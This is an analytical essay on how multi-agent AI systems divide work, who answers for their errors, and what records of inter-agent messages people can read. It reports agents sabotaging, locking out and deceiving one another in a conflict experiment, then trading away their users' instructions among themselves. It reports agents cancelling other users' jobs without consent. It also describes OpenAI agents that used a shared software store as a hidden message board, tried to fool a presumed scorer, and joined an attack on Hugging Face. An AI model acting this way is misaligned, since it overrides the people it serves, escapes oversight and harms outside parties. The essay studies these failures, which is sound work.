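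An agent that wrote every line of its files scores 0, and one that wrote half of each of two files scores 0.5. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores (0.09 + 0.09) ÷ 1 = 0.18, because most of its work is in the file it mostly wrote.

The median agent running Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview had a low score. These agents avoided conflicts mainly by staying in their own files, so their high merge rates are weak evidence that they could work together. Dividing a project by file is sensible, and many human teams do it, but some features span several files. If players can buy a sword, fight with it and find it again after saving the game, somebody has to make sure the shop, the combat system and the save file handle the sword consistently.

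Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing, though its sharing was still fairly low in absolute terms. Its game was also poor. Anthropic attributes the poor games to the models' lack of taste and need for human direction, so the experiment can't show whether more code sharing would produce a better game.

### A shared budget that no agent manages

A leader did help in a study of agents that work for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each simulated user a separate agent and had the agents share a scarce resource. Products already create such situations. The paper mentions a tool from the food delivery company DoorDash that lets several people's agents add to one group order.

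In one of their four environments, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers needed changes merged before a deadline. In a third, agents for urgent patients sought appointments at a fully booked clinic, where each new booking displaced a routine patient. The table compares teams whose members could message each other with a single agent that served everyone.

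| Environment and measure | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 single agent | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished work, relative to the optimum | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merge deadline: value of merged changes, relative to the best plan | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

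In the fourth environment, which involved group orders and bookings, the single agent fulfilled one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did.

Many agents in the budget test never acted. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at least once in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams had different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole drop. Every agent owned its user's jobs, but none was responsible for deciding which jobs deserved the budget.

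Some agents made that decision without asking. The GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The group may therefore benefit when an agent overrides work it doesn't own, but a researcher whose job it cancels has good reason to object.

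Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Every version did better than the leaderless team at every group size. With a lead told to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight also beat the single agent, but the largest groups did not.

In the merge deadline case, Opus 5 agents that received the release manager's order of priority did about as well without a lead as with one, so setting priorities may matter more than having a leader. A person could have supplied that order in a sentence. Anthropic's chief executive prompt may also have achieved so little because it named someone to give assignments without settling what the game most needed.

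In the clinic, agents often failed to act on information they had. Opus 5's team missed some cases in which facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In 80% of these, some agent had all the facts by the end, and in 57%, the agent dealing with the patient had them when it took its last action but still didn't make the booking. Instead of booking, Sonnet 5's agents often offered a place on a waiting list or advised the patient to go to the emergency department.

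The most effective remedy was a set of instructions that limited when an agent could pass the patient on. Each agent had to book a same-day visit, act on relevant information even if it came from another caller, and finish the booking before ending the call. The teams' success rate rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, above the single agents' scores in the table. The researchers tested these instructions only on the teams, so the single agents might have improved with them too.

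### Three agents with contradictory instructions

The users in *Worse Together* could often compromise, but in another of Anthropic's experiments only one user could get what they had asked for. Three agents running the same model each had to convert a program on a shared server from Python to another language. Each agent's instructions named a different language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each up to four hours long.

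All the models quickly took the others' changes for deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged one another's work, shut one another out of the server and disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four types:

- force, when one agent locked the others out;
- passivity, when all but one agent refused to take part any longer;
- truce, when all three agreed to stand down or settle the matter some other way;
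- no settlement within the time limit.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. But the 98% measures only how the runs ended. In some Mythos runs, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done, so a truce doesn't mean the agents behaved well throughout.

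Agents that reach a truce don't necessarily follow their users' instructions, either. In many of the successful episodes, the agents cleaned up, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. That seems right, because the choice of language belonged to whoever was in charge of the program. In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The agent that wanted Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and handed over the program, abandoning their own users' instructions.

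The agents had settled the question among themselves when three people should have discussed it. Each agent owned its conversion task, but that didn't give it the right to bargain away its user's request. It could have stopped work and reported the conflict, leaving the decision to the users.

A single supervising agent would probably notice two contradictory requests in its context, but when the requests go to separate delegation trees, no agent sees both. If two employees passed the same complaint to two supervising agents, the customer might be refunded twice, even though each tree had a clear owner for the refund. The payment system could prevent this by refusing a second refund for the same charge, but it can't determine which employee is right if one wants to refund the card and the other wants to give store credit.

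### Intelligent AI Delegation

A user who finds that an agent has dropped her instruction will want to know who answers for it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose a framework for such questions in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026). They argue that delegation includes transferring authority, responsibility and accountability as well as splitting up a task, along with clear roles and some basis for trust.

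In the refund case, authority is the right to make the payment, responsibility is the duty to see it through, and accountability is having to answer for it afterwards. "Transfer" is a poor word for accountability, because delegation adds an accountable party without releasing the earlier one. Under the paper's own rules, an agent remains accountable for the whole task it accepted and can't excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor. If the payments specialist makes a mistake, it answers to the supervising agent, which still answers to whoever gave it the task.

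Under the paper's rule of "contract-first decomposition", an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If a result would be too subjective, costly or complicated to check, the agent has to split the task further until each part matches an available check, such as an automated test. When agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B checks C's work and signs a statement that it has done so. A then checks B's own work and B's statement, without inspecting C directly.

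The rule works quite well for a refund, because software can check the order numbers and the amount. The letter is harder to check, and splitting it into a greeting, an explanation and an apology wouldn't make the apology any easier to verify. Eventually a person has to read the letter, or the shop has to accept a result that nobody has properly checked.

The parts can also pass their separate checks and still not fit together. In the gift card example, the refund was correct and the letter followed its instructions, but the two didn't match. Someone has to own a final comparison of the letter with the payment. Splitting the work further can make such errors more likely because it adds handoffs. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that checking adds overhead and suggest that short, predictable, low-stakes tasks may not justify the full procedure.

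The framework is an untested proposal. Much of it concerns future markets in which agents bid for work, leave deposits and build public reputations, a very different setting from four agents inside one shop.

### Whether an agent can be accountable

Suppose the payments specialist refunds the wrong charge. If a person did this, we would normally hold them to account by asking for an explanation, recovering the loss if appropriate, and giving them a reason to do better. An agent can produce an explanation, though Tomašev and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match its internal state. It has no money to repay the loss. A reprimand is fairly pointless, since the specialist's context may disappear when the run ends and a new instance will start without any memory of the reprimand.

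The paper offers deposits and reputations as substitutes. If an agent has to put up $500 before taking a task and forfeits it after a serious error, the company or person who funded the agent bears the loss. The deposit may still improve the agent's behaviour, because it gives the funder a reason to fix or withdraw the agent.

A reputation can be useful even if the agent doesn't care about it, because others can stop choosing an agent with a bad record. This works best when the record predicts what the agent will do next, so an old record may be a poor guide if the builder replaces the underlying model. Reputation also can't help a root agent choose among subagents that share the same model and tools, as they do in OpenAI's interface.

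Accountability can therefore pass through an agent to another person or organisation, but it can't usefully end with the agent. If an outside company runs the payments specialist, the shop can compensate the customer and then claim the money back under its contract with that company. If the shop runs all four agents, it answers for all of them. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about discounted fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

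Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for long delegation chains, where nobody can expect the user to audit an agent several levels down. At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens below it or stop and ask the user for new authority. Accepting liability is meaningful when a solvent company has agreed to back the agent, but it would change nothing in the shop's own tree of agents, because the shop is already liable. Stopping to ask works in both cases and makes most sense before an action the shop can't undo, such as sending the letter.

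### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

The shop must compensate the customer, but that doesn't settle who inside the shop did something wrong. The builder wrote the standing instructions, the finance department set the refund limit, a manager approved the system, and the employee made the request. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty in government in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, and called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result.

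Thompson argued for judging individuals by what each contributed, with allowances for ignorance and compulsion. But ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have expected mistakes of that general kind, even if they couldn't have predicted the specific one. He rejected two common alternatives: putting all the blame on the person at the top, because that person may have known or controlled very little, and spreading it over the whole organisation, because that treats people who did very different things alike.

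This applies well to agents. The builder could not have known that the supervising agent would leave the gift card out of one particular sentence. But agents often omit details when they brief each other, and a builder at a shop that sells gift cards could have required the payment method in every task message. The builder's share of the blame depends on that earlier choice. Unlike in Thompson's case, some of the contributors here are agents, which can't carry blame. People shouldn't automatically take on the blame that a person in the agent's place would have carried, since some errors may have been so unlikely, or so hard to prevent, that nobody acted badly.

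In practice, blame for a failure may go to whoever was closest to it. Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones* names this pattern after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the anthropologist's comparison, a human operator takes the blame when an automated system they could barely control fails, which protects the system and its makers.

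One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve. The valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because the light was out. The employee in the refund case is in a similar position when she reads that "the refund is on its way". She can tell that the payment system accepted the refund, but she may have no way to see whether the money arrived.

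Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding people to a delegation chain merely to absorb liability. Requiring the employee to approve each refund can have this effect if she sees only the amount. The shop learns very little from her approval about whether the charges were duplicates, but her name is on the decision. It would be fair to blame her if she could see two different order numbers and approved the refund anyway. Blame should depend on what she could have known and done before the money moved, which can be hard to establish afterwards if the record has gaps.

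### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act puts its duties on organisations, chiefly the "provider" that develops a system or has it developed and the "deployer" that uses it. Its strictest rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. A refund assistant would not normally be one. A supervising agent that sends job applications to specialists and ranks the candidates probably would be, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Three articles bear directly on who answers for such a system:

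| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can oversee it effectively, understand its limits, override its output and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

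Article 26 is the closest the Act comes to a rule against moral crumple zones. A company that had an untrained recruiter approve the ranking, with no authority to reject it, would not have complied. But the Act doesn't specify how these duties apply inside a delegation tree. Article 12 requires records relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, but it doesn't make clear whether those must include every message between the agents.

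These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Guides written before the change give the old date for the listed uses, 2 August 2026.

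Singapore has addressed agents more directly, but its guidance is voluntary. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework says that people remain accountable for what agents do. It advises organisations to divide responsibilities clearly among their own decision-makers, product teams and users, and with outside suppliers. It recommends human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions, and warns that people may start to approve actions too readily. This is more useful to the shop than a general statement that someone must be in charge, because a shop that follows it has to decide in advance what the builder, the manager and the employee must each do.

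### Keeping a person's name on the work

Organisations are still working out where to draw such lines. Qadri and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, report on a persistent agent that several teams used at a large technology company. Its arrival disrupted unwritten rules about how people worked together, and people had to renegotiate the agent's role and how far to trust it.

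In Linear, a product that software teams use to track their work, each issue (a bug or a planned feature) can have one assignee. When someone gives an issue to an agent, the agent appears as a delegate and a person remains the assignee. Colleagues can therefore see which agent is doing the work and whom to ask about it.

Being named as an issue's owner doesn't give someone the time or information to supervise the agent. Someone with two hundred delegated issues could easily become a moral crumple zone. But the convention helps with work that would otherwise belong to nobody. If the shop kept the employee as owner of the customer's case until the money arrived, the rejected refund would come back to her the next morning, and she could ask the customer for another card.

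## What a person can read of the agents' exchanges

Keeping the employee as owner of the customer's case helps only if she can find out what the agents did. When the rejected refund comes back to her the next morning, she has only the supervising agent's message that the money was on its way. More detailed records of the run exist, but she can't open most of them. Since June 2026, developers who use OpenAI's coding tool have often been unable to read the instructions one agent gives another.

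### Five layers of record

A run of the refund system can leave five kinds of record. The table is for a system that the shop's software team built on a model provider's interface, so the employee is the user, the team is the developer and the shop's management is the employer. In a coding tool, the user and the developer are usually the same person.

| Record | Who can read it | What it leaves out |
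|---|---|---|
| Final answer | User, developer, employer and provider | The assignments, the failed attempts and anything the supervising agent didn't include |
| Progress display | User, in the form the developer chose | Usually the specialists' text and their tool calls |
| Stored trace | Developer; employer, if it has arranged access; provider, for as long as it stores the run | Steps inside other companies' agents, and anything the software didn't save |
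| Messages between agents | Provider; developer, unless the provider encrypts them | Why one agent gave another a certain instruction |
| The model's reasoning | Provider; others get a summary at most | Whatever affected the output without appearing in the text |

In Codex, each turn ends with a message to the user, even when the main output is code on the user's machine. OpenAI gives the example "I added the architecture.md you asked for". A programmer can open the file to check it. The employee has nothing similar to open, so she depends much more on the final answer.

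The developer decides what the user sees while the agents are working. In one of OpenAI's code samples for Multi-agent, the root agent's text goes to the user's screen and the subagents' text goes to a log, labelled by agent name. Another sample discards everything except the root agent's final answer. These are sensible defaults, since text from several agents at once would be hard to follow, but they give the user only one agent's account of the work.

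A stored trace holds more if the developer's software saves it properly. According to a comment in OpenAI's sample code, the completed response may include items that never appeared as separate events during the run. A program that logs only live events can therefore miss some items.

Even a complete trace doesn't show what an agent still had in its context at a given moment. When OpenAI's servers compact a long context, they send the shortened version to the developer's machine in encrypted form, according to *Codex Is Still Open Source, but You Can No Longer See* (2026), an essay on the yage.ai site. Codex can't read this version but sends it back with the next request. If the supervising agent learned about the gift card early in a long job and compaction then removed that detail, the trace would still show that the agent had received it, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that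 the agent had ignored it.

An employer may get a different selection. The blog ckik-dev, summarising an OpenAI post on running Codex safely, lists what Codex can export to a company's logging system: user prompts, approvals of tool calls, tool results, the use of outside tool servers, and decisions to allow or block network requests. OpenAI also includes audit logs in its Enterprise and Edu plans. Messages between agents aren't on ckik-dev's list. A security team could learn from the listed items that an agent ran a command and that somebody approved it, but not which instruction led to the command.

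The model's reasoning is the text it generates before its visible answer. Codex has long received this text in encrypted form too. OpenAI's interface can supply a readable summary, but not when Multi-agent is on. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, complained in July that code reviewers who had relied on such summaries now had only the changed code to work from.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always match what produced its answer, so the loss is smaller than it may seem. Still, reasoning sometimes contains facts that the answer omits. In the earlier example, the records specialist reported "two charges, one order" without mentioning that the old archive hadn't responded, though its reasoning might well have included that fact.

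### Forty agents and one conversation

The gap between what agents write and what the user reads grows quickly with the size of the tree. Suppose each agent starts three others, to a depth of three levels below the supervising agent. The number of agents is

1 + 3 + 3² + 3³ = 40,

and the user converses with one of them. Each of the other 39 receives at least one task message and returns at least one result, which makes 78 messages between agents. With the user's request and the final reply, there are 80 messages, of which the user has written one and read one.

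Twenty-seven of the forty agents are also on the lowest level, farthest from the user, where much of the detailed work probably happens. Three other agents have each reworded the request before it reaches one of these, and any finding passes back through the same three before the user sees it. Another level of delegation would raise the total to 121 agents, with at least 240 messages between them.

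Reading all 78 messages at a minute each would take the user well over an hour, and she delegated the job to save time. She needs to be able to open the right message, or have someone else open it, when something goes wrong.

### How Codex came to encrypt task messages

Codex changes files and runs commands on a developer's machine, and it saves a log of each session there. Before June 2026, the log included the task messages in plain text. A developer could open it and read, for example, "Review the authentication changes and report regressions."

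On 5 June, OpenAI merged a change into Codex's public source code that encrypted these messages in MultiAgentV2, the newer of Codex's two systems for running subagents. The change covered the messages that start a subagent, send it information or give it more work. According to the yage.ai essay, a task message now travels like this:

1. The parent agent's model writes the message on OpenAI's servers.
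2. The servers encrypt it and send the ciphertext to Codex on the developer's machine.
3. Codex stores the ciphertext, and sends it back unchanged when it starts the subagent.
4. The servers decrypt it and put the plain text into the subagent's context.

The subagent therefore works from ordinary text, but that text never reaches the developer's machine. Codex is open source, so anyone can inspect the program, but it cannot decrypt the message. Another change removed the previews of encrypted tasks from Codex's list of agents.

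On 13 June, Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, filed a public complaint as issue 28058 on GitHub, where OpenAI publishes Codex's code. In *Regression*, Remizov (2026) traced the problem to the change of 5 June. Programmers use "regression" for a change that breaks something that used to work.

Whether developers could read the messages depended on the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that for a while, developers using GPT-5.5 couldn't turn the encryption off even with the setting meant for that purpose. OpenAI apparently then returned GPT-5.5 to readable messages. It continued to require encryption for Sol and Terra, the two larger GPT-5.6 models, so developers who wanted readable task messages from that family had to use Luna, the smallest.

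The developer could still see in the log when a subagent started, which tools it called, which commands it ran, what code it changed and what result it returned. But if a subagent deleted the wrong file, the developer could no longer tell whether the parent had told it to or it had misread a correct instruction. The developer would need to fix the first mistake in the instructions for the parent and the second in those for the subagent.

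Developers also objected on principle. *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions échangées*, a French trade report, quotes the developer who opened the issue as warning against building Skynet, the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films, and then being unable to audit it. Another developer called the lack of transparency catastrophic. According to the report, some stopped using subagents or turned to open-source alternatives.

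According to The Decoder, several developers also complained that subagents failed to receive their tasks because the message could not be decrypted, sometimes even when the parent and subagent used the same model.

### A readable copy beside the encrypted one

Remizov proposed that OpenAI keep sending subagents encrypted messages but also save a readable copy of each one. According to Vaughan (2026), who writes a blog about Codex, each call that creates a subagent would have to include this copy in a field named `task_message`, and the other two kinds of message would get similar fields. Codex would save the readable text in the local history and traces, and it would reject a call that left the field empty. The message and its copy together could take up at most 8 KiB, or roughly 8,000 characters.

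The proposal would restore what developers lost, as long as the two texts matched. They would match if OpenAI's servers copied the message automatically. If the parent model had to write both, it might put a shorter or tidier version in the readable field, and nobody outside OpenAI could compare the two. An inaccurate copy could be worse than none, because the developer would look for the mistake in the wrong agent.

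The issue was still open on 27 July, with no official response from OpenAI, according to Vaughan. The Decoder and the yage.ai essay also found no explanation from the company for the change. People outside OpenAI have suggested several motives, all of them guesses:

- to stop competitors from training their models on the task messages;
- to protect OpenAI's methods for dividing up work;
- to treat task messages like the model's reasoning, which OpenAI already encrypted;
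- to pass information between requests without storing it in plain text on OpenAI's servers;
- to ensure that nobody alters a message on the way to the subagent;
- to use the same system in Codex as in OpenAI's cloud service.

### What a developer receives

OpenAI's Multi-agent interface, which developers use to build their own systems, also encrypts messages between agents. Its documentation, which covered models as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra, still described this encryption on 22 November 2026. The encryption was therefore not just a temporary fault in one version of Codex.

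Suppose the shop had built its refund system on this interface. When the root agent started the payments specialist, the shop's software would receive a record like this one, slightly simplified from OpenAI's format:

```json
{
  "type": "multi_agent_call",
  "action": "spawn_agent",
  "arguments": {
    "task_name": "payments",
    "fork_turns": "all",
    "message": "enc_..."
  },
  "agent": { "agent_name": "/root" }
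}
```

The software team can read that the root agent started an agent called "payments" and gave it a copy of the whole conversation so far. The team can't read the task itself, which is the string that begins with "enc". Three types of record describe the exchanges between agents:

| Type of record | What the developer can read | What OpenAI encrypts |
|---|---|---|
| `multi_agent_call` | The calling agent, the action, the new agent's name and how much history it gets | The task message |
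| `multi_agent_call_output` | The result of the action, such as the new agent's full path | Nothing, in OpenAI's example |
| `agent_message` | The sender and the recipient | The content |

On most records, the `agent` label names the agent that produced the item, but on the last type, `agent_message`, it names the recipient. A logging program that relied on this label would attribute the payments specialist's report to the root agent. OpenAI tells developers to use the separate `author` and `recipient` fields to trace the direction of a message.

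The encryption seems to hide more of what specialists are told than of what they report. OpenAI's sample code prints the text that subagents produce, so a specialist's answer can apparently reach the developer in readable form even though the copy sent to its parent is encrypted. The shop's software also receives the arguments of every call to the shop's own tools, because it runs those calls. Sending the letter to the customer is one such call, so the software would have the letter's full text.

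A developer could work around this by leaving OpenAI's feature off and writing an ordinary tool, called "delegate" for example, that starts another agent in a separate request. The application would have to receive the task message in plain text to pass it on, so it could log, shorten or refuse the message. But the developer would have to write the code for waiting for agents, messaging them and interrupting them, which OpenAI's feature already provides.

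Elsewhere in its reference documentation, OpenAI defines the content that agents exchange as either plain text or encrypted, so a readable format is possible.

Anthropic's Claude Code keeps more on the user's computer, where it saves each subagent's transcript in a separate file, according to *Create custom subagents*. A developer can open the file and compare the subagent's task message with what the subagent did. By default, Claude Code deletes these files after 30 days, whereas the EU's AI Act will require companies to keep logs of high-risk systems for six months. The developer can also delete or edit the files, so they are more useful for finding a bug than for proving to an auditor what happened. An employer that wanted reliable evidence would have to copy them somewhere the developer couldn't change them.

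### Copying, privacy and the need to investigate

Protection against copying is probably the strongest of OpenAI's possible reasons for keeping task messages from customers. Training one model on another's output, called distillation, can bring a weaker model closer to a stronger one. The Decoder notes that people had recently suspected the Chinese company Zhipu AI of distilling its open GLM-5.2 model from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

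Good task messages would be useful for this purpose, because most models are bad at writing them. GPT-5.5 was by far the best at it in *PerspectiveGap*. That gives the theory some support, but the theory doesn't fit the choice of models very well, because OpenAI made GPT-5.5's messages readable again and kept the encryption for Sol, which did much worse on that test.

The theory that OpenAI is protecting its instructions for delegation is weaker. The Multi-agent documentation prints the standing instructions that OpenAI adds for the root agent and its subagents, and they are short and rather plain. Anything worth hiding is more likely to be how the models word and divide tasks after training. Encryption also doesn't stop a competitor from collecting the commands, the code and the subagents' results, which remain readable.

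Privacy is a good reason to encrypt messages, but it doesn't explain why the customer can't have a copy. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's interface already encrypts intermediate material so that a customer's software can send it back later and OpenAI doesn't need to store it in plain text. PurePC's *OpenAI ujawnia architekturę agenta Codex CLI*, a Polish report on how Codex works, explains that OpenAI rejected a simpler design based on stored sessions because it had promised business customers not to keep their code on its servers.

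If OpenAI doesn't keep a readable copy of the task messages, the customer has the ciphertext and OpenAI has the key, and neither can read an old message without the other. This protects the customer's data from OpenAI's staff and from anyone who breaks into its servers, but an investigator could find that nobody has kept a readable version. A readable copy on the customer's machine would solve this without OpenAI storing one.

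Encryption protects the messages if someone steals the developer's laptop, but the same log contains the tool results in plain text. In the refund case, a thief could read the fraud team's note in the records specialist's search results, even though they couldn't read a task message that mentioned it.

Encrypting messages can also make privacy harder to protect. AgentLeak found that audits of final outputs miss most of the runs in which agents share unnecessary data, so a careful company would want to check the messages too. But a filter that masks sensitive fields, like the one in those tests, can't work on ciphertext. The company would have to trust the provider to filter the messages, or control what the agents can look up.

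Encrypting the task messages would make it harder for the shop to investigate ordinary mistakes, such as the letter that wrongly promised $80 on the card. If the software team could read the messages, it could see within a minute that the supervising agent had left out the gift card. Otherwise, it would have only the payments specialist's correct report and the wrong letter, and would have to guess which agent had made the mistake. It might add a warning about gift cards to the messages specialist's instructions, which wouldn't help because the specialist still wouldn't know that this customer had used one.

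Companies may also need readable messages for formal audits. Vaughan (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*, calls the encryption a compliance liability and notes that Codex's local records include timestamps but not the content of what one agent delegated to another. "Liability" may be too strong as a legal claim, because the AI Act doesn't make clear whether logs must contain every message between agents. But it is fair as practical advice, because a bank or hospital will have difficulty explaining a harmful action without the instruction that led to it.

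The case for giving customers a readable copy seems stronger, at least where agents can delete files or spend money. Distillation is a real risk, but OpenAI could reduce it in other ways, such as by offering readable copies to business customers under a contract that forbids training on them. A competitor might break the contract, but the present arrangement withholds the messages even from customers who only want to know why an agent deleted a file.

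### Finding the mistake in a complete trace

Even if the shop had every message and tool call in plain text, someone would still have to find the mistake, and a person is unlikely to read the whole trace from a tree of forty agents. Researchers have therefore tested whether a language model can find the mistake, a task they call failure attribution.

The usual aim is to find the decisive error, meaning a step that would have turned the failure into a success if the agent had got it right. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a run can contain several such steps, in which case the convention is to choose the earliest. If *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and τ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the same run with step *i* corrected, the step to find is

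*i*\* = min { *i* : *Z*(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0 }.

The best-known early test is *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025). Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs, 126 from automatically assembled teams and 58 from Microsoft's Magentic-One. Human experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log, and settled their disagreements over several rounds.

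The researchers tried three ways of using a language model to find the decisive error and the agent responsible. In the first, the model read the whole log and named the agent and the step. In the second, it read the log one step at a time, judging after each whether the error had occurred. In the third, it judged which half of the log contained the error, then divided that half in the same way, and so on until one step remained.

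The best accuracy was only 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, and some methods did worse than choosing at random. A developer who relied on such a tool would usually look at the wrong step.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the agents in the logs ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The tools have changed too. AgenTracer, a later system, uses a small model trained for the task on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps.

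The labels are also open to dispute. In the gift card case, the supervising agent made the earliest decisive error when it left the gift card out of the task message. It could also have prevented the complaint by having someone compare the letter with the payment before the letter went out. Both omissions meet the definition of a decisive error, but a tool that named the missing comparison would get no credit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that language models look bad at this task mostly because benchmarks accept only one cause.

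That is a reasonable objection for debugging, where a list of two or three places to make a repair may be more useful than a single answer. But it doesn't fully excuse the early results, because a tool that performs at about chance isn't much help, even if a fairer rule would count some of its wrong answers as right. If an outside company runs one of the agents, a list of possible causes also may not settle who should pay.

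Newer benchmarks reduce the problem by adding mistakes on purpose, so researchers know which error caused each failure. *ReCast* (2026) describes one, Who&When Pro, which is made by inserting a controlled error into successful runs and keeping only those that then fail. It has 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks, compared with the original 184 logs. But an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one, and agents don't always fail through one clear mistake. In the gift card case, for example, the task message contained nothing false but left something out.

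No single 2026 figure can be compared with the 14.2%, because researchers now test under different conditions. *BLADE* (2026) compares methods on both natural and inserted errors without giving them the correct answer to the original task, which is realistic for much agent work because nobody knows the answer in advance. *ReCast* trains on part of Who&When Pro and tests on the rest, so its method has already been trained on similar errors. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a more lenient score, which counts an answer as correct if it is within a fixed number of steps of the right one. A near miss can be useful to a developer who will read the surrounding messages, but counting it as correct raises the score without any improvement in the method.

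A company choosing such a tool should therefore test it on failures from the company's own work. The shop could take twenty old cases whose causes it already knows and see how often the tool finds the right cause. It should also include some runs that went well, because benchmarks like Who&When contain only failures, and a tool built for them may blame an agent even when nothing went wrong.

Whether an error was decisive depends on what would have happened if one step had been different, and even a complete trace records only what did happen. The most direct way to find out is to correct the step and run the rest again. For the letter, the software team would add the gift card to the task message and see whether the messages specialist then wrote the right amounts. Models don't always produce the same output from the same input, so the team should run the old and new messages several times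 each. It would also need a test version of the payment system to avoid issuing real refunds. If the task message were encrypted, the team couldn't edit it and would have to write a new one from scratch. A better letter then wouldn't show what had been wrong with the old message.

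## Communication outside the channels designers provided

Agents can pass information through any system that one of them can write to and another can read, so the shop's software team might not find out why a refund went wrong even if every message between the agents is in plain text. Suppose a bank rejects a refund to a cancelled card, and the payments specialist types "bank refused, give store credit next time" in the notes field of the customer's record. A month later, the customer has a new card and is due another refund. The supervising agent asks for a refund to the new card, but the payments specialist reads the note and issues store credit.

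Although the message log for the second refund would be complete, nothing in it would connect the task message about a card to the result about store credit. The tool calls that wrote and read the note would appear in the full traces, but in two runs a month apart, and each would look like ordinary database work. A builder who sets up a shared memory for agents knows to look there, whereas nobody thought of the notes field as a way for agents to communicate.

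Such channels aren't always harmful. In Anthropic's experiment with contradictory instructions, many of the agents that reached a truce apologised and arranged the truce through text files and commit messages (the short descriptions programmers attach to saved changes).

### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI used an improvised channel to organise an attack on another company. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates the abilities and behaviour of AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

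On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same internal store, where users could see one another's activity. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task used the store to post a request for help. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible. A log of official messages between the agents would have been empty, so it would not have shown this request.

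Three hours after the first post, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

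The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they found a shortcut to the expected answers, but they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject the shortcut. Most of the later work on the board, including the attack, was an attempt to learn how this scorer worked or to deceive it. According to METR, OpenAI wasn't running any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Anyone at OpenAI who knew how the scoring worked could have corrected the mistake in a sentence, but each new agent picked up the mistaken belief from the others on the board.

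### What happened to agents that found the board

"OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one agent wrote in its reasoning. Agents that found the board usually started posting at once, and many took on work that had little to do with their own tasks.

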